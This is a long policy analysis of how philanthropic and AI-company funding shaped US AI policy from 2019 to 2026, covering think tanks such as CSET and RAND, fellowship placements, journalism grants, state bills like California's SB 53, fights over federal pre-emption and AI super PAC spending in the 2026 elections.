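When Open Philanthropy made CSET's founding grant, it worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and so cause premature regulation. It also said it would have to reconsider its support if the director, Jason Matheny, left. Matheny moved to the White House in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million that August.

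### The chip export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. CSET is an obvious possible source of the policy. It specialised in AI and national security, and its founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology as well as Matheny and Ben Buchanan, who had both gone on to work in the White House.

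CSET's research plausibly informed the controls, but that is an inference from what people studied and where they later worked. Officials had their own reasons to worry about China's military use of AI and might have written similar rules without CSET.

The evidence is more direct for the following year, when the administration moved to close loopholes in the first set of rules. In October 2023 Matheny, by then RAND's chief executive, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He was well placed to know, but he was also describing the success of his own organisation. His remark doesn't show which parts of the rules RAND affected.

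Horizon fellows later worked on export controls. One supported them as a staff member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules. Both received offers to stay in government.

It is also unclear whether the controls are what the donor wanted. In 2019 Open Philanthropy complained that security officials were too focused on technological superiority, and warned that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. Supporters often defend export controls as a way to preserve America's lead over China. Others see them as a way to keep dangerous systems out of a rival military's hands, which is closer to the donor's own aim. Officials can use independent advice for purposes that the donor who paid for it doesn't share.

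Political support for the controls has been mixed since then. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy top chips before foreign customers. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress dropped it from the final bill that December. The same month, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell Chinese buyers its H200 chips, which the earlier rules had kept out of China.

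### RAND and the October 2023 executive order

The executive order on AI that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, is better documented. Section 4 required developers of the most capable models to report on their training and safety tests, and required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop testing standards.

Politico and RAND agree that RAND contributed to the order but differ on how much. Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in the fourth section. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND also said that its researchers were answering requests from policymakers and that Matheny had no role in crafting the order. These accounts could both be true, because officials may ask for draft language and then rewrite it.

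In a Senate Commerce Committee letter to RAND (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who opposed the order, pointed out that it contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023. This match doesn't show whether RAND's advice came before the decisions, because the testimony took place only six weeks before the signing, when officials may already have settled much of the text. Other experts could also have recommended the same things.

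Cruz also stressed that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023. But Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates $10.5 million of that to October, the month of the signing, so about two-thirds of the money came too late to pay for much of the drafting. The $5.5 million given in April is more likely to have paid for it, though RAND also had other income and long-standing relationships with the government.

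If RAND's involvement did change Biden's order, the change lasted less than 15 months, because Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Some of its ideas came back on June 2, 2026, when Trump signed an order telling the government to test advanced models for cyber capabilities before release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. Senator Warner's office (2026) called the new order partly "a rehash of proposals" in the 2023 order. The think tank Third Way (2026) complained that presidents had built up and torn down AI safeguards "by the stroke of a pen" several times since 2023.

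A donor could read the 2026 order as a delayed result of the earlier research, because officials had a worked-out policy to go back to. Founders Pledge gives philanthropy less credit, arguing that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond whatever their politics. Its example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can break into computer networks on its own. If so, something like the 2026 order would have come anyway, and research could at most have improved its details.

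The agencies that carry out these policies are also vulnerable. A week after the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had reined in CAISI, the testing unit. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites that report and praises the unit's work with leading AI companies.

### What became of the fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed more than 80 fellows in full-time jobs since 2022, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. In 2025 it told applicants on the job site Rise that more than 90% of former fellows had moved into full-time policy roles. When Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, Founders Pledge found that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. "Policy" includes think tanks, so these figures don't show how many former fellows work in government.

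High placement rates are also weaker evidence of a fellowship's effect on policy than they look. A congressional office that takes a Horizon fellow gets a trained expert without paying the salary, so it has good reason to accept even if it would never have created the job itself. Horizon also selects people who are willing to work for government pay in the long run, and many of them might have entered policy through another programme. The government's own technology fellowship, the U.S. Digital Corps, graduated its largest class in July 2026. Scott Kupor, the federal personnel chief, said that the government "has starved for talent" (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

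All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This is useful evidence, but it comes from a small group who benefited from the programme, and Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

A better test would follow applicants who narrowly missed selection. If 70% of them also ended up in policy, compared with 90% of fellows, the programme would have added about 16 people to the field for every 80 it placed, not 72. The comparison still wouldn't show what those 16 people changed or whether their offices would otherwise have hired someone just as good, both of which are harder to measure.

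Some of the benefits are unrelated to AI. When the Chronicle asked for highlights of the first year, Zwetsloot named a fellow who had helped run the federal programme that sent out free Covid tests and masks. Zwetsloot expected most of the benefits to be long-term and hard to pinpoint, and argued that fellowships are too small to replace permanent government expertise.

### Did the fellows give one donor too much influence?

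In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Fortune). Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading work on AI legislation with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each of whom had a funded fellow working on AI or a related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI developers, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

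Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant catastrophes and away from present harms, where rules would cost technology companies more. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to companies that Congress might regulate, including a $30 million commitment to OpenAI in 2017. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that a licensing regime would entrench the few companies able to comply with it, according to The New American, a conservative magazine.

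The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and the federal government, as Lazzaro explains.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that the funder had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. He said Horizon's founders had first run the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that the relationship had been "really hands-off" from the start. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and leaves the agenda to fellows and their hosts. It also refuses money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes.

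These replies deal with direct control, but a funder can influence a programme without giving instructions. Funding fellows in AI and biotechnology, and not in housing or tax, reflects the donor's priorities. A fellow who hopes for a later job in the same network may also learn what its members care about. But a senator can ignore a fellow's advice or send the fellow away, and the senator's permanent staff have their own views.

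Horizon's income is more varied than in 2022, though tax filings don't show by how much. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists about $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. About 40% came from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy's lobbying arm. Another 59% came through sponsors of donor-advised funds, such as the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, whose filings don't show which donors recommended the grants. Some of them could be the same donors who gave the 40%, or people with very different politics.

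The Washington Examiner found that by autumn 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which makes a partisan plan unlikely. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays arguing against predictions of an AI apocalypse.

But the Examiner also found fellows working on a policy that many effective altruists support. Senator Banks hosted a fellow while his office wrote letters about Nvidia's business in China, and he later introduced the GAIN AI Act. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the paper that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". The Banks case is a poor example of that,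 since the bill would have restricted sales by Nvidia, the most valuable company in the AI supply chain. It does support the narrower complaint that fellows may work on subjects their funders care about.

This evidence shows that one network paid for staff in many of the offices writing AI policy, and that a voter who looked up a senator's campaign donors would not have learned about this funding. It does not show that any fellow changed a bill because a donor wanted it.

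### Paying for journalism

In October 2026 the Tarbell Center announced that it would give at least $10 million to newsrooms and media ventures by the end of 2027. It had given about $400,000 over the previous four years, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), so the new program is about 25 times as large. The program's first grants were $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast made with NPR, and $250,000 for NPR's team covering power and influence. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) described the center as close to the AI safety movement.

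*Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists reporting on AI companies, lobbying, campaign finance and Chinese AI among the center's priorities. Newsrooms keep full control of what they publish. The center says it keeps donors separate from its own work and stays separate from the newsrooms it funds. It names anyone who gives more than $10,000.

Those rules matter because Coefficient Giving, which also funds groups that lobby and campaign on AI, provided 89% of the roughly $26 million Tarbell has received, by Manifund's count. A newsroom with a Tarbell grant to investigate political money would have to look as hard at those groups as at the companies they oppose. Companies fund journalism programmes too. OpenAI added $5 million in cash and $5 million in product credits to fellowships that help local newsrooms use AI (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10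 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*).

Donors who have reviewed Tarbell disagree about how much more it needs. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, found that its reporters prepared better and made fewer factual errors than more senior journalists. He knows their work because they often interview him, but he is hardly independent, having also given Tarbell $10,000. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz liked the programme but doubted that the field needed more investment, because technology reporting was already plentiful and growing. Another donor, Marcus Abramovitch, worried that Tarbell was growing very fast without being especially cost-effective.

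These reviews assess the quality of the journalism and contain little about its effect on laws. The clearest example of reporting that drew a response in Congress is Politico's own work on Open Philanthropy and RAND. In September 2024, Cruz repeatedly cited Politico's December 2023 story about the executive order when he demanded the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on it.

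## What have funded lobbying and public campaigns done to AI law?

Lobbyists and campaigners work closer to the final decision than researchers do, and votes and vetoes are public. Donor-funded groups helped write California's law on advanced AI, and since 2025 they have campaigned against several federal attempts to override state AI laws. But they rarely acted alone. Unions, child safety groups, state officials and sometimes AI companies wanted the same results, and often had more political influence.

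### What an advocacy group does

Much of the work happens before the public hears of a bill. In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill. Its staff help draft the text, look for a legislator to introduce it and then run the campaign. While the legislature sits, they brief the aides of committee members, answer objections, negotiate amendments and count likely votes. Before a hearing they look for witnesses, such as an engineer who can explain a safety test or a parent whose child came to harm after talking to a chatbot. If the bill passes, they lobby the governor's staff.

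Advocates spend much of their remaining time building coalitions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group led by the former Oklahoma congressman Brad Carson, does a lot of this work. In June 2026, 203 state legislators signed a letter against a federal bill that would have limited their powers. Two state senators, a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican, led the effort "in collaboration with" ARI, according to State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*. Many of the legislators would have objected anyway, but a joint letter required someone to circulate the text and collect signatures.

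ARI also held a press conference on the bill with union leaders, child safety advocates and legal scholars (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Over 200 state lawmakers call on Congress*). Such events let a group with few members of its own get its argument into the news. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) quoted one of the speakers, the Fordham law professor Zephyr Teachout.

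Advocates turn to petitions and advertisements when private persuasion isn't working. These campaigns usually count as grassroots lobbying. Lobbying disclosures don't break spending down by bill, so outsiders can rarely tell what one campaign cost.

### California: a veto, then a narrower law

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

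Three groups sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a research charity that Open Philanthropy had supported. Encode began as a youth movement. Its donors include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks from technology. Economic Security California Action works mainly on economic inequality.

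OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener weakened the bill, said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both chambers passed it by large margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

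The sponsors had persuaded the legislature but not Governor Newsom, so more money for persuading legislators would not have helped much at that stage. Newsom's stated reason for the veto may not have been his only one, since technology companies matter a great deal to California's economy and had lobbied hard.

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project, another advocacy group. The new bill dropped the audits and the liability provisions. It required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

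The sponsors did much to keep the issue alive after Newsom's veto, but other circumstances had also changed. An expert group he appointed after the veto had recommended more transparency, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final votes, and the bill required much less of companies than the vetoed one. SB 53 therefore better illustrates donors paying for a second attempt than advocates overcoming industry opposition.

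The practical effect of California's SB 53 is modest so far. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, reports in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that xAI complies by publishing a cursory account of its safety practices, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. Bullock still considers the state laws extremely influential. New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same transparency requirements, and a 2026 federal draft copied some of SB 53's text almost word for word.

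### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who co-wrote it, later ran for Congress. Encode and other safety groups supported the bill, while technology companies and investors urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken it. In June, a contributor to Lawfare (2025), a website on law and national security, defended RAISE and SB 1047, arguing that insisting on federal rules alone would produce worse regulation.

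Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it afterwards. The amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept some powers that California lacks. Its Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules under the act, although Bullock doubts that a state financial agency could regulate Californian software companies as well as the federal government could.

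The companies didn't get a veto, but they got much of what they wanted in the bill's content. SB 53, a similar California law, probably contributed to both results. Companies would soon have to comply with it, so Hochul could sign the bill without requiring much more of them. It also gave her an obvious model for the changes they wanted.

### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to their tax and budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A coalition of civil rights and consumer groups called its scope "sweeping" in the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). ARI, Accountable Tech and the consumer group Public Citizen gathered 25,000 petition signatures in two weeks, according to ARI's Chris MacKenzie. The child safety group Common Sense Media later announced that the count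 had passed 60,000, in *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*.

Sixty thousand signatures come to about 1,200 per state, too few to worry many senators. The opposition from state officials was stronger, with 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objecting to the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn is a Republican from Tennessee, where a state law protects musicians from AI imitation. She negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, then abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium clause.

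The idea had more support than the margin suggests. Cruz, the clause's chief advocate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the moratorium failed because of how its drafters had to write it for reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but restricts what the bill can contain. By this account, many of the 99 would support pre-emption in some other form.

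Republicans controlled the Senate, so Blackburn and the Republican governors probably affected the result more than any petition did. Donor-funded groups helped by organising opponents who had little else in common and by regularly supplying reporters and congressional offices with objections. The clause seems unlikely to have survived even without these groups, though it might have come closer.

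### Pre-emption by order and by framework

Efforts to pre-empt state AI laws continued after the vote. In November 2025 President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republicans tried to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill and gave up in December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* lists the priorities of ARI and similar groups as protecting children, preventing AI-assisted crime, national security and long-term risks from advanced models. This broad agenda makes it easier for the groups to recruit allies, but harder for them to accept a deal that covers only national security and long-term risks.

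Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law, so he directed the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for legislation. Under it, states would keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, but would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*).

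Most of these attempts offered little to replace the state laws. Carnegie Endowment (2025) research on earlier disputes found that Congress does not usually override state law without a federal replacement, and is most likely to regulate when supporters of regulation and an industry coalition can compromise. The next proposal attempted such a compromise.

### What the Great American AI Act offered

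Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which Trahan had called "morally bankrupt". Bullock reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and that Trahan agreed after seeing what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to computer networks. Two more Democrats and two more Republicans backed the draft (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

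The text ran to 269 pages and covered schools, labour statistics and research computing as well as safety. Its main requirements applied to companies that develop advanced models and have more than $500 million in revenue. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes penalties of $1 million per violation. The table compares the safety provisions with the state laws that already existed.

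| Subject | State laws | The draft |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and incident reports | Required in California, New York and Illinois | Required nationally, with the Commerce Department able to set a minimum quality |
| Outside audits | Required in Illinois, in general terms | Required nationally, by auditors whom CAISI licenses |
| The federal testing unit, CAISI | Not applicable | Permanent legal status and $100 million a year |
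| New state laws on AI development | Allowed | Blocked for three years |

Some safety advocates liked the draft partly because of its audit provisions. In Illinois, developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors there to compete for business by being lenient. Under the draft, CAISI would have written rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and could have revoked their licences.

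The draft also had gaps. A developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have had to act on the auditor's advice. The draft protected employees who reported a violation of federal law, but not those who reported a serious but legal danger. Bullock says Trahan's office seemed willing to fix both problems. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen warned that the bill would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it.

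### What it took away

The draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. "Development" included training a model, adjusting it and deciding before release whether it was safe enough. States could still have regulated how people used a model after release. The White House had made much the same distinction in its framework.

Trahan argued that the draft made the toughest state rules national, and that states could help the Justice Department enforce them. But nobody could be sure how many other state laws it would pre-empt. The draft's phrase was "specifically regulating", which no earlier pre-emption statute had used. Bullock compares this wording with two alternatives. A ban on state laws "relating to" AI would cover almost any law that mentioned it, while a ban on laws that "expressly" regulate development would cover only those that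 explicitly said they did. The draft's wording falls somewhere in between.

Bullock expects courts to judge a law by its practical effect rather than its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in practice regulated how slaughterhouses operate, a subject federal law reserves to the federal government. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law regulating companies that run chatbots for children if the only realistic way to comply was to train the model differently.

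Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden parts of a Texas law that bans developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, California's law on disclosing training data, and a Colorado law on automated decisions. The larger loss would have been future state laws. In 2028, legislators might have wanted much stronger rules for much stronger models and been unable to enact them.

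*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, objected that pre-emption had become a "litmus test" and that the two sides disagreed about what deal was on offer. Bullock partly agreed. Bullock thought most of the safety groups and many child safety advocates would probably have supported the bill or stayed neutral if the sponsors had made clear that they meant to replace only the state laws on catastrophic risk.

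### The campaign against Trahan

Opponents began campaigning before the draft bill came out. In May 2026 ARI, Encode, Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Design It For Us and a local chapter of the progressive network Indivisible launched a petition asking Trahan not to co-sponsor a pre-emption bill. It soon had 3,800 signatures (MacKenzie, *Voters Warn Trahan*). ARI started its advertisements on June 1, three days before the draft was released. By then the petition had passed 4,000 signatures, and more than 40 organisations had written to Trahan (MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*).

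The advertisements barely mentioned audits or safety plans. One cut from footage of 1960s civil rights marches to a warning that "AI oligarchs" wanted to roll back those rights and that Trahan was on their side. The other played "Amazing Grace" over headlines about chatbots, suicide and a school shooting. Keller, a Massachusetts columnist, puts the cost in six figures in *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle*. Keller called the advertisements character assassination and noted that Carson had been far more measured in a Boston Globe article, conceding that the draft left many state laws alone.

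Americans for Responsible Innovation objected mainly that the Great American AI Act would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a ceiling. In *GAAIA and Pre Deployment AI Law Preemption* (2026), the group said it often welcomed incremental progress and would not reject a federal framework merely for being too modest. Demand Progress' joint letter, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), agreed that parts of the draft were worthwhile but opposed accepting pre-emption to get them, since Congress could pass them separately.

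Others objected for different reasons. The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the bill a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry. Massachusetts disability and good-government groups wrote to Trahan on June 17, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called pre-emption a "non-starter". NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, disliked the audits, and the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

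Public opinion in Trahan's district is hard to judge. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which opposed the draft, published a poll in which 63% of constituents were against Trahan's efforts to "weaken" laws on catastrophic risk. Few people would say they favour weakening such laws, and the result might have been different if the question had also mentioned new federal audits.

The bill faced so much opposition that it would probably have failed even if ARI had spent nothing. Its sponsors were fairly junior and had no visible support from their party leaders. ARI's money may have made the rejection faster and louder, and it helped make Trahan's voters aware of the dispute.

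### Was it a mistake?

In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics and liked the draft, argues that the campaign was a bet with a serious downside. He thinks the draft's opponents made two reasonable choices. They expected public concern about AI to grow, so that waiting would bring a better deal. They had also built a very broad alliance against the 2025 moratorium, and most of its members would never trade pre-emption for rules on extreme risks. He worries that the next legislator who cares about advanced AI but disagrees with the coalition on other subjects may conclude that proposing a compromise leads to attack advertisements. Keller made a similar point, noting that Trahan faced only token opposition for re-election and that the advertisements mainly alienated an ally.

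Delaying legislation also has drawbacks. On June 12 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock saw this as a result of the lack of legislation, which leaves officials to improvise with uncertain legal authority and gives the company no settled procedure.

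Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but also judged it "net-negative as written". States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, so a weak federal bargain might have stayed in force much longer than intended. Bullock badly wanted a federal law, so this judgment strongly supports ARI's position on the bill.

It is weaker support for the advertisements, because opposing the text and offering narrower pre-emption language would have protected the same state laws. ARI could reply that private objections had already failed to stop Trahan, and that legislators narrow a clause only when keeping it hurts them politically. Whether the strategy works depends mostly on what Congress passes next.

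### Where federal legislation stands

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced the audit and transparency provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. The new bill sets different duties for developers of different sizes. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors' summary still promises uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, so the disagreement about states remains. Demand Progress and its allies had asked Congress to consider the useful provisions on their own merits, but the sponsors may have split the draft only because it was too large to pass.

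Eleven AI bills left House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The day before, Representative Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, had urged House leaders to act immediately (U.S. Representative Lori Trahan (2026), in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but expected a slow process. In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have a stricter bill that would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before release. An opinion article in Fortune, *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), warned that the argument over pre-emption could sink needed legislation.

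Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 expires, and its supporters must start again. Democrats will then control Congress, so groups that want stronger rules should get better terms. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto what passes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push legislators towards lighter rules. Londono writes for the libertarian Cato Institute and would welcome that.

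### How much public mobilisation did donors pay for?

Donors paid for much of the organised campaigning on pre-emption. Open Philanthropy made large grants to ARI's charity and its 501(c)(4), and Encode's grants came from the Future of Life Institute and Tallinn's fund. These grants paid for staff, websites and advertisements. The people who signed petitions were unpaid, but there were few of them. 4,000 signatures is fewer than one for every thousand Massachusetts voters.

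PauseAI US and Humans First also try to turn public unease into political pressure. PauseAI US organises protests and sends volunteers to congressional offices to ask for a halt to developing more powerful AI. It was still looking for donations in 2025, when ARI and Encode already had large grants. Volunteers make such a group cheap to run but don't guarantee influence. No federal law has come close to imposing a pause.

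Companies also fund this work. In July 2026 Public First Action began a $15 million effort to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic is a major donor to the group, so not all of the $15 million should count as philanthropy. Carson helps lead both the Public First network and ARI, which makes it hard for the public to separate company money from philanthropy.

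The largest popular movement concerned with AI, local opposition to data centres, owes little to any of these groups. Opponents worry about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Chow reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that their anger helped Democrats win important races in November. Voters also sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

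Donors could pay for more of this campaigning. Charities may support ballot measures within the usual lobbying limits, since tax law treats that support as direct lobbying. But residents who vote against a data centre because of electricity prices don't necessarily want audits of AI models, and they might lose interest if the developer paid for its own power station.

The movement has already had more success in the House than the safety groups have. On September 16, 2026, while the 11 AI bills waited, the House passed a bill on data centres' energy costs, the Associated Press reported. The bill would require state regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need.

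## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 elections?

Two networks of political committees, Leading the Future and Public First, spent most of the AI money in the 2026 congressional elections and took opposite sides on regulation. Leading the Future lost every competitive general election race it entered, and Public First lost the race it spent the most on. Most candidates did about as well as the rest of their party, so the results are weak evidence of what the money changed.

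### The two networks and their donors

Leading the Future, a political network launched in August 2025, favours light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. It backs Democrats through one super PAC, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission. By April 2026 the network had announced more than $140 million in donations, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

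Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future and supports stronger safeguards. Its central organisation is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) with ties to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy backs Democrats, Defending Our Values backs Republicans, and Public First PAC passes money to both. Several smaller groups also support candidates who favour regulation. The best funded is Guardrails Alliance, which draws on tech workers and teachers' unions.

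*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) traces the largest gifts to both networks. The table combines them with figures from Axios and from *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

| Donor | Amount | Recipient | Whose money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $50 million | Leading the Future | Investors |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | Leading the Future | OpenAI's president and his wife |
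| Anthropic | $40 million | Public First Action | A company |
| Dario Amodei | $1 million | Public First PAC | Anthropic's chief executive |
| Other donors to Public First Action | At least $30 million | Public First Action | Undisclosed |
| Donors to Guardrails Alliance | $11.7 million | Its super PAC and 501(c)(4) | Tech workers, unions and others |

The $30 million is an inference. Brad Carson of Public First Action said in April that the group had more than $50 million on hand, and Anthropic had given only $20 million by then.

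None of this money was charitable in the legal sense. The closest thing to philanthropy was money that people with no obvious financial stake in AI rules gave from their own after-tax income. Curi describes one such donor, Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community. He gave to candidates of both parties because he feared that a "deep-pocketed and ruthless" industry group would scare politicians into silence. Curi reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million, but that figure doesn't measure philanthropy because it also includes gifts from AI company staff.

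### What Anthropic's money could pay for

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that the group may not use them to influence any candidate's election. Some news coverage gave a different impression, such as Bloomberg Government's headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

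Between April and June, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, its Democratic super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The group could have done this without breaking Anthropic's condition, since it had at least $30 million from other donors. But the condition probably had little practical effect, because the group could use Anthropic's money for public education it would have funded anyway and spend its other donations on elections. Outsiders can't check how it divided the money, since its other donors are anonymous.

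### How much the networks spent, and where

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). About $50.2 million of that helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. White runs Tech Influence Watch, which tracks political spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries.

Gage uses a tracker run by the news site Transformer, which showed total spending of $72.3 million as of November 6. The two trackers probably include different committees. By Transformer's count, safety groups and their allies spent $44.4 million, and groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million. The safety side spent about 60% more on candidates, although Leading the Future had announced far more in donations.

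Leading the Future spent less than its opponents expected. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff objected, and the network finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. Its spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept, says the network sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

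Most of the money went to primaries. In The Intercept's analysis, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election in the end, mostly in safe seats.

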